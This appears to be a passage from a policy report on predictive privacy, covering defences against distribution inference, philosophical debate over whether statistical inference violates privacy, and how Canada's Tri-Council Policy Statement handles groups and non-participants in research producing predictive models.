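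A company that wants to hide a property of its whole dataset has to change that property or make it harder to observe. Huang and colleagues suggest training on a subset whose proportions match figures that are already public, which leaves the model less data to learn from. They also suggest altering how randomly a language model chooses its words, so that its output no longer reflects the training data. This may fail if the attacker knows the usual setting or has the model's parameters. In *Distribution inference risks*, Hartmann (2022) found that methods that learn causes instead of associations were more resistant to one kind of distribution inference.

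Wang and colleagues' QuanText changes the data before publication. Even if every record that mentions diabetes were deleted, the ages of the remaining patients might reveal how common the disease is. The program therefore constructs alternative mixes of the sensitive property and the features related to it, and picks one at random from those closest to the real one. A language model then rewrites the texts to fit that mix, for example by turning an approving tweet about climate change into a disapproving one while reusing phrases from the original.

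Wang and colleagues tested this on 3,000 political tweets and on sets of 600 medical conversations. As they strengthened the protection, the attacker's average error rose from about 1 percentage point to 10. A combined score for how closely the new texts resembled the originals fell from 0.85 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe this drop in resemblance as minor, and it may be for someone who needs realistic text. But a researcher estimating how many people hold an opinion would face the same 10-point error as the attacker. The altered data could also make a stigmatised illness seem more common in a community than it is.

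The program's formal guarantee holds only if the language model follows its instructions perfectly and a text's style reveals little about its content. Wang and colleagues could not measure how much style reveals, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the attacks they tried.

Lu and Sridharan instead add noise to a model's parameters, in amounts adapted to the data and to the way records might leak. They prove an upper limit on predictability that is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²), where σ² sets the amount of noise. Halving the limit requires a σ² of 3, and reducing it to a tenth requires 99. For linear regression, they measure the loss of accuracy by the change in the model's predictions. Their limit on this loss grows in proportion to σ², so it is 33 times as high for the stronger protection. They prove that less accuracy is lost than with uniform noise when the original model fits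 the data well.

Protecting a sensitive fact does not make an algorithm less useful if the fact has no correlation with what the algorithm publishes. A customer-service chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, because it can answer questions well without revealing that most of the company's customers have low incomes. A model that estimates cancer from purchases cannot, because its predictions depend on the correlation that would have to be removed.

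## Whether predicting something about a person or group violates privacy

Protecting the neighbour with the loyalty card could justify giving up a model that detects cancer only if predicting something about her reduces her privacy.

Suppose some of a shop's customers have the same illness, and none of them has told anyone. The shop uses a model trained on data from volunteers abroad to analyse its own sales records, and concludes, often correctly, that particular customers are ill. The customers may have lost privacy, or the shop may have wronged them in some other way or done nothing wrong.

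A person can lose privacy without anyone violating a right. A man who faints on a train reveals something about his health to the other passengers, but they do not wrong him by seeing it. One can therefore accept that predictions reduce people's privacy and still deny that they violate anyone's right to it.

### The case for predictive privacy

Mühlhoff holds that predictions like the shop's can violate privacy. His argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

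1. Privacy protects people against others who obtain sensitive information about them without their knowledge or against their will.
2. A model can produce such information about people who never disclosed it, by comparing them with many others who did.
3. An organisation that bases decisions on this information can affect people's well-being and freedom as much as if it had stolen the information.
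4. Therefore, an organisation that predicts sensitive information about people in this way, and makes decisions based on it, violates their privacy.

The first premise is the most disputed, because it covers information someone has estimated as well as information someone has taken. Mühlhoff does not derive it from a full theory of privacy. He also uses "sensitive" broadly, so an insurer's forecast of what a customer will cost counts as sensitive if it seriously affects her, even if it includes nothing about illness.

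In 2021, Mühlhoff counted a prediction as a privacy violation only if it led to decisions that affected somebody. He called this a pragmatic condition and left open whether a prediction that nobody acts on could violate privacy. A later version of his definition requires only that unequal treatment could result.

Mühlhoff has two reasons for including wrong predictions among privacy violations. The first is that they can do the same harm as correct ones. If a woman loses a job offer because an employer's software predicts that she is pregnant, she loses it whether or not she is. The second is the prediction gap, the step from a probability to a single answer about one person. A model may show that 60 per cent of people with data like hers belong to some category, which is a fact about those people as a group. Anyone who treats her as a member of the category is making a bet about her, and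 Mühlhoff thinks this disregards her dignity and her freedom to determine who she is. He objects even when the prediction is correct, so he denies that greater accuracy makes unequal treatment more legitimate.

These reasons show that an inaccurate prediction can wrong someone, but not that the wrong is a loss of privacy. A woman can also lose a job because of a false rumour, and the usual complaint about such a rumour is that it is defamatory. Mühlhoff accepts that predictive privacy can be violated without anyone learning anything, as when software rejects an applicant automatically. His concept is then mainly about how organisations treat people, which makes it similar to the concept of discrimination.

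In 2024 Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argued that the danger begins earlier, when a company finishes training a model. The company can then estimate the sensitive fact about anyone whose auxiliary data it has or later obtains, an ability Mühlhoff calls "prediction power". This ability matters before the company uses it because the company can apply the model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. If protection begins only with the first prediction, each person can object only to the estimate about herself, and only if she finds out about it.

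But having a power is different from using it. The 2024 argument is about a potential threat, so it supports rules about who may train and keep such models better than it supports the claim that training one already violates somebody's privacy.

### Why calling inference a violation might condemn science

The opposing view, that prediction can violate privacy, became prominent in a dispute over the 2020 United States census, whose data the Census Bureau planned to protect with differential privacy. Critics used a preliminary version of the protected data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate as those made with the older census data, and the critics concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

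*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines et al., 2021), by ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography, replied that the critics had misunderstood what privacy is. It uses a version of Dwork's example of Mary the smoker. Anyone who knows that Mr S, who is 40, smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, but researchers established the link before he was born, so their work cannot have leaked his data. Bun and colleagues argue that to call this conclusion a privacy violation would be to "define science to be a privacy attack".

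*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to measuring privacy loss by how much a publication changes an observer's beliefs about a person.

Bun and colleagues add that a prediction of ethnicity describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and is not really about the individual, because it changes when she moves house. Suppose that 10 per cent of the people in her district belong to a minority, and that her surname is 20 times as common in the minority as among everyone else. The odds that she belongs to the minority are 1 to 9 without her name and 20 to 9 with it, a probability of 69 per cent. If she moves to a district where the minority makes up 1 per cent of residents, the odds with her name become 20 to 99 and the probability falls to 17 per cent, although her ethnicity has not changed.

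Mühlhoff also thinks that such an estimate describes a population and not the individual, but he concludes that nobody should treat her as if it described her, while Bun and colleagues conclude that the Census Bureau has not exposed her. Both can be true, because the Bureau published statistics about a population, and someone else has to look up a particular woman's name and address and apply the statistics to her. The story of Mr S begins with someone being told that he smokes, and the letter does not discuss who might want to know this or what they might do with it.

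Mühlhoff does not condemn science, and he gives the link between smoking and cancer as an example of beneficial knowledge. He contrasts it with a model that predicts a rare, incurable genetic disease from easily available data. Anyone could apply such a model to people who do not know they are ill and may not want to know, so he thinks society should debate whether to let it circulate.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites the computer scientist Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, for the view that inferences about a population are science and therefore no privacy risk. Jayaraman and Evans reply that this holds only if the observer already knows the population well. They agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode that a model creates a privacy risk if it lets someone make better guesses about an individual than they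 could without it, whether or not the model was trained on her data.

In a test on Texas hospital records, an attacker picked out the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker who had 5,000 similar records was right about 62 of the 100 without the model and about 64 with full access to it. An attacker with only 50 records was right about 24 without the model and about 50 with it. Training the model with differential privacy did not remove the risk.

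The attacker would have learned almost as much if any one patient had been left out of the training data, but not if nobody had trained the model. The claim that "the same conclusion would have been reached without your data" may therefore be true for each patient individually but false for the patients as a group. This supports Cormode's view that a released model can expose people, but it does not show whose right the release would violate, since no single patient's record made the difference. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, also question the assumption that learning about one person from other people's records can never violate her privacy.

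### What people give up when they disclose something else

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who discloses one fact, such as that they smoke, also gives up privacy over whatever others can infer from it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that knowing something about a person does not in itself violate his right to privacy, though spying on him to find it out may. She also thought that people can waive the right by accident, for instance by leaving a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that a person can waive a right only intentionally. For example, someone who absent-mindedly leaves his keys in his car does not give up his right to the car.

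Rumbold and Wilson apply this to Annabel, an imaginary actress who posts her DNA online to encourage people to donate theirs to research. She has a rare disorder that she keeps secret, and she does not realise that a geneticist can detect it from her DNA. A researcher called Brian does so and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he violates her right to privacy, because she intended to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis.

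On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right if he met her at a party and deduced the disorder from her stories, even if he told nobody. They accept this surprising consequence but limit it. The duty lapses when a person cannot help drawing the conclusion, and it covers only facts that he has reason to think she wanted to keep private. An infringement can also be justified, so a health service might be allowed to predict cancer to warn people.

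Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite principle, that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, discovers that owners of such trucks usually vote Republican, and correctly infers that Jones does too, which Jones wanted to keep private. Every step was legitimate, so Mainz cannot see how Tim could have violated Jones's right to privacy.

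Mainz argues that if Rumbold and Wilson were right, a man who knew about the correlation and could not help drawing the conclusion might have to look away whenever his neighbour drove home. They could answer that such a duty would be too demanding, but Mainz thinks this answer fits badly with the importance they give to privacy. His objection has some force against a duty to control one's thoughts, but much less against a duty on companies, because a shop chooses whether to run a program that infers illnesses from its customers' purchases.

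Mainz's principle also permits less than it first seems to. He accepts that companies obtain much of their data illegitimately, and the principle does not cover inferences from such data. He also describes a man who asks a friend for harmless-sounding facts, knowing that they reveal an illness and that the friend does not realise this. Mainz suggests that this might count as deception, in which case the man would not have obtained the facts legitimately. A shop that offers loyalty cards to predict illnesses, knowing its customers are unaware of this, seems to be doing much the same.

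Lauritz Munch views inference less favourably. According to Mainz, Munch sees no privacy difference between learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning it by statistical inference. Mainz replies that people object to the X-ray because of how it obtains the information, whereas an inference may start from information that someone already holds legitimately.

Some inferences also differ from an X-ray because their output hardly depends on whether the inferred fact is true. An X-ray of a locked case would look different if the case were empty, but the hypothetical loyalty-card model gives the same 24.6 per cent to every customer who shows the buying pattern, ill or healthy. Munch's comparison is more convincing for an untested mother whose child carries a rare variant that the father lacks, because the child's result would almost certainly have been different if the mother did not carry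 the variant.

### Discrimination, stigma and domination

Some philosophers think the wrong lies entirely in how people get or use information. In *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that acquiring information is something that happens in a person's mind, not an action, and that nobody can have a right that it not happen. People can have rights only against certain ways of getting information and certain uses of it. If the shop obtained its records and its model properly, only its use of the results remains to be judged.

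Predictions may discriminate against the people they concern. Discrimination law traditionally protects people on the basis of particular characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter points out that algorithms also sort people into groups that match none of these, such as dog owners. She argues that such groups can work like characteristics people cannot change, because members may not know that the group exists, understand what it means or be able to leave it. A person refused a loan for belonging to such a group can do little about it. Wachter therefore wants discrimination law to protect algorithmic groups too.

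This approach explains why people may welcome an estimate from a health service but object to an insurer holding the same one. It also explains why making predictions more accurate does not fully solve the problem. Mühlhoff describes two kinds of bias. The first comes from wrong predictions about a group, and the second from accurate predictions that perpetuate an injustice. The American COMPAS system, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of the first. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Better data might reduce such errors, but it would still be unfair to deny people jobs because a model had correctly predicted an illness.

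Two other wrongs, stigma and domination, can occur even if no decision treats people unequally. A report can stigmatize a whole community. A company dominates people if it could interfere in their lives whenever it liked, even if it never does. The argument that the danger begins once a model is trained fits domination better than a loss of privacy, because the company has power over people before it makes any prediction about them.

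### Four test cases

The positions come apart in the following cases:

- An employee of the shop runs a very accurate model on a woman he knows and correctly concludes that she is pregnant. He tells nobody and treats her as before.
- The model is just as confident about a woman who is not pregnant. Her manager sees the result and promotes somebody else.
- An insurer refuses to cover everyone whom the loyalty-card model gives a 24.6 per cent chance of being ill.
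- A health authority publishes the rate of a stigmatised illness in a town, and nobody applies it to any resident.

| Case | Mühlhoff's predictive privacy | Inference as science | Discrimination, stigma or domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and confident, not acted on | Open in 2021; later, a violation if unequal treatment could result | No leak | No discrimination |
| False, acted on | Violation | No leak | Discrimination |
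| Weak, acted on | Violation | No leak | Depends on whether the refusal is unfair |
| Group average, never applied | None in 2021; later, depends on what could result | No leak | None, unless the report stigmatises the town |

The case of the curious employee is difficult for anyone who thinks discrimination is the only wrong. He has not treated the woman any worse, but she would probably feel that he had pried into her life. Persson and Savulescu could object that running the model on her is an improper way of getting information, but they would then be objecting to more than how the information is used. The philosopher Rima Basu, whom Mühlhoff cites, offers another explanation. She argues that people can be wronged by what others believe about them, and that someone who reasons like Sherlock Holmes treats a person as an object whose behaviour is to be predicted.

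The false prediction is awkward for Mühlhoff's view, because the manager has learned nothing about the woman and now believes something false. Mainz finds it strange that a false belief could violate someone's privacy. But she may still lose some privacy, since she may have to reveal the truth about her body to correct the mistake. To fix systematic errors, Mühlhoff wants organisations to check how their predictions turn out and retrain their models, but he admits that following people up for this purpose also raises privacy concerns.

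The insurer's refusals show how broad the definition of predictive privacy is. It sets no minimum level of confidence, and it counts a forecast of costs as sensitive if the forecast has serious effects. An insurer that charges young drivers more because other young drivers have had accidents might therefore violate the privacy of any driver who did not know about it, though few people would describe their complaint about such a premium as one about privacy. Seeing the wrong as discrimination raises a different problem. The refusals look unfair because 441 of the 585 people are healthy, but a perfect model would let the insurer refuse only those who are ill, which many people would consider worse.

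The published average is the hardest case for those who regard inference as science. Suppose that 3,800 of a town's 4,000 residents have the illness. Nobody needs any particular resident's data to reach this figure, so on their view publishing it leaks no one's data. Yet any outsider can infer from it that someone from the town has a 95 per cent chance of being ill. Mühlhoff's later wording may be too broad, because almost any finding about a group could lead to unequal treatment. It might therefore cover much of the medical research that he wants to allow. A First Nation that had kept such a figure confidential could also object to its publication even if no outsider ever thought less of its members, and neither discrimination nor stigma would explain that objection.

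### The word and the rules

Part of this dispute is only about what to call a privacy violation. Bun and colleagues defend publishing census statistics, but they do not defend insurers who use such statistics to turn people away anywhere in their letter. Mühlhoff expects society to weigh predictive privacy against other values, such as safety, and accepts useful medical research. Both sides could allow the census tables to be published and forbid insurers from using them to refuse people.

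Statistical offices and Mühlhoff have practical reasons to prefer different words. People answer a census partly because they trust the promise of confidentiality. If confidentiality meant that nobody could infer anything about anyone, no statistical office could keep that promise and publish anything useful. Mühlhoff wants to use the word "privacy" because it names an established right. He thinks society will never seriously weigh the harm of predictions against their benefits unless it recognises that predictions affect this right.

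Other disagreements, including one about consent, would remain even if everyone used the same words. If the wrong is a loss of privacy, a job applicant who freely agrees to have her health predicted has little to complain about. But if the wrong is discrimination, her agreement does not make it fair to reject her for an illness she may never develop.

Another question is whether a model or prediction can violate privacy before anyone uses it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want regulation to begin when a model is trained. If only using a prediction can violate privacy, a shop can keep a model that predicts cancer and a list of its customers' scores without violating their privacy, until it sends the list to an insurer.

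## How Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement treats groups and people who did not take part

In Canada, a research ethics board (REB) must approve most research involving humans before it begins, so the board can consider how a predictive model might affect people before anyone trains it. Boards apply the Tri-Council Policy Statement, a joint policy of the three federal agencies that fund research in health, in natural sciences and engineering, and in the social sciences and humanities.

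The Panel on Research Ethics, which the agencies created in 2001, develops and interprets the policy. The version in force is the Panel's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, which replaced one from 2018. The agencies issued it in January 2023, despite the date in its title, according to Community-Based Research Canada's *Updated Tri-Council Policy Statement* (2023).

The Panel on Research Ethics' Q&A *Scope* explains that the policy binds every institution eligible for the agencies' funding, typically universities, colleges and their affiliated hospitals. They must apply it to all research by their staff and students, including research funded by others or conducted abroad. A few other bodies, such as Health Canada, have adopted the policy voluntarily, but a supermarket chain that studies its own customers does not have to follow it.

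In the policy, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" generally marks guidance on how to interpret its principles. Many passages about groups use "should" or "may".

The 1996 and 1997 drafts of Canada's first joint policy included a section on research involving "collectivities", meaning groups with their own customs and recognised leaders, roughly what this report calls organised groups. The policy that the agencies adopted in 1998 left this section out. It had a section on Aboriginal peoples, but this only described good practices, because the agencies thought they had not yet discussed the subject enough with the peoples concerned. The second edition, in 2010, included a full chapter of articles on research with Indigenous peoples, Chapter 9. The general section on collectivities never returned, so other groups depend on provisions scattered through the rest of the policy.

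### An individual right and a risk to groups

In Chapter 5, the Panel on Research Ethics defines privacy as "an individual's right to be free from intrusion or interference by others". An important part of this right is control over information about oneself, which researchers respect by letting a person consent or refuse. But the chapter's privacy risks include harm to participants, "or groups to which they belong", when researchers collect, use or disclose personal information. A group can therefore face a privacy risk without having a right to privacy. Kammourieh and her co-authors took this view of passive groups, such as algorithmic ones, while Chapter 5 applies it to every group, including those that can speak for themselves.

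The definition of privacy risks covers a group only if it includes a participant, and covers harm only if it comes from personal information, which the Panel on Research Ethics defines in the policy's glossary as identifiable information about an individual. If researchers discover from records without names that a town has a high rate of a stigmatised disease, the finding may harm the town, but on a strict reading this is not a privacy risk.

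In Chapter 1, the Panel on Research Ethics treats harm to a group as a matter of welfare. It recognises that research can stigmatise a group, lead to discrimination against it or damage its reputation. Researchers can learn where harm might arise by talking to the group while designing a study. How much weight a research ethics board gives the group's welfare depends on the research and the people involved. The Panel says that considering the group's welfare does not mean putting it before that of individuals, but it does not automatically put individuals first either. If a patients' association feared that a study would make its members uninsurable, while the volunteers hoped for earlier diagnoses, the board would have to weigh the two without a set rule.

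The glossary defines harm as anything that has a negative effect on participants' welfare, but it defines risk as the possibility of harm to participants or to third parties. Read literally, the first definition rules out the harm to third parties that the second includes. This is probably a slip, since Chapter 2 mentions harms "to participants and to others".

The focus on participants also affects how closely a board examines a study, because boards set the level of review mainly by the risk to participants. If taking part is no riskier than the relevant parts of everyday life, the board can usually delegate the review instead of meeting in full. A study that only uses volunteers' receipts and medical records might qualify for delegated review if it protects the data well. The delegated reviewer can still consider how the resulting model may affect people who did not take part, but a serious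 risk to them would not necessarily require full board review.

### Rules that protect groups in practice

Under Article 2.3, researchers may observe people in public places without a board's approval if they do not intervene, the "individuals or groups" they observe have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and the published results do not allow anyone to identify specific individuals. A study may therefore need a board's approval because a group reasonably expects privacy, but the condition on published results protects only individuals.

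In Chapter 10, on qualitative research, the Panel on Research Ethics says that people at a religious service or in an online group may expect observers to treat what happens there as private to some degree, even if anyone can attend. The Panel also recognizes that identifying "individuals, groups or communities" in a publication can breach privacy. This is the closest it comes in these chapters to saying that a group has privacy. A few paragraphs later, however, it requires research ethics boards to ensure that a proposal protects "the privacy of the individual".

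Article 5.3 and its accompanying guidance require researchers to take reasonable measures against inadvertently identifying individuals or groups in publications. An anthropologist might change the name of a village, but health researchers often cannot, because a local disease rate is of little use to a health service without the location. The duty covers only inadvertent identification, so it does not stop them from deliberately naming a town.

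The guidance on Article 5.2 covers aggregate data that researchers give to people in authority. Researchers must warn prospective participants that such data may be disclosed, especially if this could put them at risk. The Panel on Research Ethics uses research on drugs in a penitentiary as an example of aggregate data that can lead to reprisals. Suppose 60 of a penitentiary's 400 prisoners answer a survey, and 45 of them say that they use drugs. The researchers may not give the warden results that identify a prisoner without that prisoner's written consent, but they may give him the total. He might then order searches of every cell, including the cells of prisoners who heard the warning and refused to take part.

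The guidance on Article 5.1, which covers confidentiality, lets some members of a group overrule another member's wish to be named. Suppose researchers interview eight women from a cancer support group, and one wants her name printed. If the others object because naming her may harm the group, the researchers must keep all eight anonymous. The rule binds only the researchers, so she can still tell her story to a newspaper.

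Probably only the women who gave interviews have this veto. The guidance refers to "other members of the participant group", which most naturally means the people taking part. The guidance on Article 10.4 supports this reading, since it allows a researcher to accept a waiver of anonymity unless it would compromise other participants' welfare. A ninth member of the support group who declined to be interviewed would have no clear right to object, even though readers might recognise her too.

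### Who counts as a participant

Under Article 2.1, participants are people whose data, biological materials or responses are relevant to answering the research question. The definition does not depend on whether they agreed to take part or know about the study. If a university obtained a shop's purchase records for 9,000 customers to test a model, all 9,000 would be participants. A shop employee who supplied sales figures as part of her job would not be, because the research is not about her.

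The Panel on Research Ethics says it focuses on participants because they "bear the primary risks of the research". This is true of a drug trial, in which volunteers take the drug, but less true of a study that trains a predictive model. The volunteers in such a study already know their diagnoses, and most of the people who may lose a job or an insurance policy because of the model's estimates never took part.

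In research involving communities, the policy requires research ethics boards to consider the risks and benefits from the perspectives of the participants, the community and its individual members, "who may or may not be research participants". Chapter 2 gives the example of a study of how common sexually transmitted infections are in one neighbourhood.

Suppose researchers test 400 of the neighbourhood's 4,000 adults and find that 60 of those tested have an infection, a rate of 15 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the whole city. The news may distress the 60 participants, but they can seek treatment. The neighbourhood may gain a bad reputation, but it may also learn what is causing the infections and address it. Individual residents may suffer from the association, but they may also gain access to extra health services.

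The other 3,600 adults gave no sample, but someone who knows only where one of them lives may now put her chance of being infected at 15 per cent instead of 3. If people with symptoms were more likely to take the test, the true rate is below 15 per cent, and the residents who gave no sample suffer from a reputation based partly on who volunteered.

Chapter 2 makes researchers responsible for engaging the community and reducing the risks to all three. They should design the study so that the likely benefits to the community and its members outweigh the foreseeable risks. This guidance is stronger than the passage on group welfare in Chapter 1, and it protects people who gave no data. But it works best for groups that researchers can talk to. For example, a neighbourhood may have a residents' association or a local clinic, and for research with the Deaf community the Panel suggests including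 a Deaf person on the research team.

The glossary defines a community as a group with a shared identity or interest that can "act or express itself as a collective". Shoppers above a purchase threshold cannot do this. Chapter 2 also mentions risks to "other defined groups", and the threshold literally defines the shoppers as a group. A board could therefore consider the risks to them, but the researchers would have nobody to engage with.

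### Relatives and people with shared ancestry

In Chapter 13, on genetic research, the Panel on Research Ethics observes that genetic information may reveal something about a participant's relatives and about others with the same ancestry. Researchers must therefore submit a plan to the research ethics board for managing what they discover. The plan must take account of the risks and benefits for participants "and others who may be affected".

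Under the chapter, participants still make most of the choices. Suppose a woman in a study carries a variant that greatly increases the risk of breast cancer. Her sister, who has never been tested, has about a one in two chance of carrying it too. If the researchers share individual findings, the participant must be able to refuse hers, because the right to privacy "includes a right not to know". She must also be able to say whether she wants her relatives told. In exceptional cases, such as when treatment could prevent a serious disease, the researchers may tell them against her wishes.

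The chapter does not describe how the sister could exercise a right not to know. She would already learn a lot from a letter asking whether she wanted information about a hereditary cancer. If the participant said nothing, the sister would still not have made the choice herself, and she might have wanted the warning.

Article 13.5 requires researchers who want to recruit several members of a family to obtain each person's consent. Article 13.6 covers genetic studies that recruit people because they belong to a particular community or group. It "may be appropriate" for researchers to discuss such a study with members or leaders, but they also need each participant's consent. The Panel warns that leaders and members may disagree and that either may put pressure on the other. Under this article, a leader cannot enrol a member or formally block the study. Chapter 9, which applies to Indigenous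 peoples, gives communities more authority.

These provisions do not settle the status of people whose genotypes researchers calculate without testing them, as deCODE did for close relatives of the Icelanders it had tested. Their status depends on whether a calculated genotype counts as their data, a term the glossary does not define. If it does, the relatives would be participants under Article 2.1, and researchers would need their consent or a board's permission to proceed without it. If it does not, the relatives are third parties whose risks the board may weigh.

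### The loyalty-card study under the policy

Suppose a Canadian university ran the hypothetical study in which 1,000 volunteers shared their purchases and medical records. The volunteers would be participants, with the usual protections of consent and confidentiality. Under Chapter 1, an informed choice also depends on understanding the foreseeable risks "both to the participant and to others". If the researchers can foresee that the model may be used on other shoppers, they should tell the volunteers. A volunteer who disliked this could refuse to take part, but the model would hardly change without her data.

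A relative whose illness appears in a volunteer's questionnaire is harder to classify. If the researchers use a family history of cancer in the model, an aunt's diagnosis is relevant to the research question, so on a literal reading she is a participant, even though nobody has asked for her consent. The Panel on Research Ethics' *REB Review* discusses a similar case, in which researchers write about their own lives and mention other people. It says those people have a right to privacy protections whether or not they count as participants, and it asks boards to consider risks to "non-participants' privacy". This clearly acknowledges people who took no part, but it concerns those whom a publication might identify.

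The neighbour who has the illness but never heard of the study would not be a participant while the researchers trained the model. If people with her illness count as a community, the board must consider her as a member of that community. The researchers could consult a patients' association about the risks.

Her position would change if the researchers tested the model on the shop's 9,000 other customers. All of them would become participants, and the researchers would need their consent to use identifiable records unless the study met the six conditions of Article 5.5A. Among other things, the researchers would have to show that they need identifiable records, that asking for consent is impossible or impracticable (not just inconvenient), and that using the records is unlikely to harm the customers. A board could reasonably refuse if the shop would receive the list of flagged customers.

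If the researchers then wanted to warn the 585 flagged customers, Article 5.6 would require them to get the board's approval for how they made contact, and the potential benefits would have to clearly outweigh the risks. The board would have to consider that about three in four letters would alarm people who do not have the illness.

The 441 healthy people the model flags would have these protections during the test, because the researchers would be using their data. They would not have these protections if the study ended with training and someone else applied the model later. They do not belong to the group the model is meant to find, so the requirement to consider individual members of a community does not cover them.

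It also does not cover the man who buys neither running shoes nor medicine and pays more for insurance because others look healthier. A board that wanted to consider him could cite the risk to "third parties", the welfare of society as a whole, or the principle of justice in Chapter 1, under which research should not unduly burden any segment of the population. All three are broad enough to include him, but none directs a board's attention to him.

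The policy has no specific provision for non-members like these. There is nothing about them in the glossary, Chapter 10, or the Panel's published interpretations on scope, ethics review and privacy. The glossary uses "non-members" only for reviewers who do not sit on the board. It uses "non-participant" for a type of research in which the researcher watches without joining in.

### Data that a board may never consider

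A board can weigh a study's risk to a group only if it reviews the study. Under Article 2.4, researchers do not need board review if they rely exclusively on anonymous information collected for another purpose, as long as their work does not generate identifiable information.

The exemption for anonymous information covers only information that never had names or other identifiers attached to it. If somebody has permanently removed the identifiers, the policy calls the information "anonymized", and its reuse generally needs approval. The Panel on Research Ethics' *Privacy and Confidentiality* explains that coded data can also count as non-identifiable if the researcher has no access to the key.

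| Information that researchers want to reuse | Board approval | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Required | Required, unless the board accepts the six conditions |
| Coded, and the researcher has no key | Required | Not generally required |
| Anonymised | Required | Not generally required |
| Anonymous from the start | Not required, unless the work could generate identifiable information | Not required |

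The purchase records in the loyalty-card study would not qualify for the exemption even with every name removed, so anyone in Canada who reused them under the policy would need review by a research ethics board. In *REB Review*, the Panel on Research Ethics asks boards in such cases to look for new risks to the people the data came from and to "the group or community to which they belong".

Nobody has to ask these questions about information that was anonymous from the start. The Panel on Research Ethics' *Broad consent*, a guide to using data in future studies, gives the example of an online survey about university students' sleep and academic performance. The researcher collects no names, email addresses, student numbers or IP addresses, and does not ask the students about later uses of their answers. The Panel concludes that the researcher may still put the answers in an open repository,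 and that other researchers may use them without a board's approval unless their work could generate identifiable information.

Suppose another researcher uses the answers to train a model that estimates which students are likely to fail, based on how many hours they sleep. Training the model identifies nobody, so no board has to approve it. The board that approved the original survey could not have assessed a model that nobody had planned. A university could later run the model on data from a fitness app and use the estimates to decide who gets a scholarship, which would affect students who had never answered the survey.

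The distinction between anonymous and anonymised information makes little sense as a protection for groups. Two files could contain the same answers, one from a survey that never asked for names and the other from a survey whose names were later deleted. A model trained on either file would make the same predictions about people who took part in neither survey, but generally only the second file would require a research ethics board's approval. In November 2024 the Secretariat on Responsible Conduct of Research invited researchers, in *Reflecting on the TCPS definitions of "anonymous" and "anonymized"*, to discuss the difficulties that the two definitions may cause.

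One official interpretation could close part of the gap. In an answer about ancient human skeletons, the Panel says the exemption applies only if the work does not generate identifiable information "of a community or group". The quoted phrase does not appear in Article 2.4, and the policy elsewhere defines identifiable information as information that may identify an individual. If boards applied the Panel's reading to data about living people, a study that revealed a stigmatised disease in a particular town would need approval. The model based on the sleep survey would still be exempt, because it does not single out a community.

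The Panel on Research Ethics states in *Scope* that researchers whose work is exempt from review must still follow all the policy's guidance relevant to that work. The researcher with the sleep survey should therefore think about the welfare of groups, although no board will check that she does.

### After the research ends

The policy covers research, which it defines as disciplined or systematic work intended to extend knowledge. Article 2.5 excludes studies that an organisation uses exclusively to assess, manage or improve what it does. In *Scope*, the Panel likewise counts a project that investigates why people accept a product as research, but not a test intended only to improve the product.

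The policy can therefore cover some uses of a model and not others. A doctoral student who runs the model on another shop's customers to find out whether it still works is doing research and needs approval. A hospital that runs it only to improve its own appointment reminders does not need approval, even if the hospital is otherwise bound by the policy. The policy does not apply at all to a shop that uses the model to decide who gets advertisements, or to an insurer that uses it to set premiums. The Panel suggests that work outside the definition of research may still benefit from independent ethical advice, but nobody has to seek it.

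The board's decision before training may therefore be its only chance to influence what a company does with a model years later. It is not entirely clear whether the board should try. Chapter 1 requires researchers to consider how the knowledge they generate might affect society as a whole, but Article 2.10 directs boards to evaluate risks "attributable to the research". That article was written to separate the risks of a study from those participants already face, such as the illness they are being treated for. It does not settle whether an insurer's later decision is attributable to the researchers who made it possible.

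In its guide to broad consent, the Panel on Research Ethics notes that anyone, including people who are not researchers, may download data from an open repository, and that neither the original researcher nor the research ethics board can ensure that every later use respects the original consent. Researchers must tell participants about these limits and should put only non-identifiable data in open repositories. These precautions protect the people in the data, but the guide has no corresponding rule for releasing a trained model.

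A board could ask researchers to publish their findings without the model, or to share the model only with health services that promise not to use it for insurance. Neither step would stop a company with similar data, perhaps a retailer with a pharmacy, from training its own version.

### Guidance on artificial intelligence

The Panel on Research Ethics has not filled these gaps with guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). As of June 2026, the new guidance listed on its home page covered public emergencies and studies that involve several boards, but not AI. The agencies and the Canada Foundation for Innovation have published joint guidance, *The use of generative artificial intelligence in the development and review*, but it covers funding applications and their review.

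Individual institutions have begun to write their own rules. Carleton University's *Preliminary Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Research* (2024) requires researchers to tell the board if they use or develop AI at any stage of a study, including data analysis. A board would then at least know that a study was going to produce a model. The *Carleton Research Ethics Board Update* (August 2026) described the guidance as still a work in progress and reported that the board's office was drafting wording on AI for consent forms. Guidance from Island Health, a health authority in British Columbia, asks researchers early on whether their work with AI is research or quality improvement.

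Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators adopted a resolution on 15 September 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (FPT Privacy Regulators, 2026). When they announced it on 29 October, they called on the health research agencies to update national research ethics policies with more detailed guidance on AI. They also called for better training for board members and urged health researchers to refine how they assess risks and benefits "to individuals and groups".

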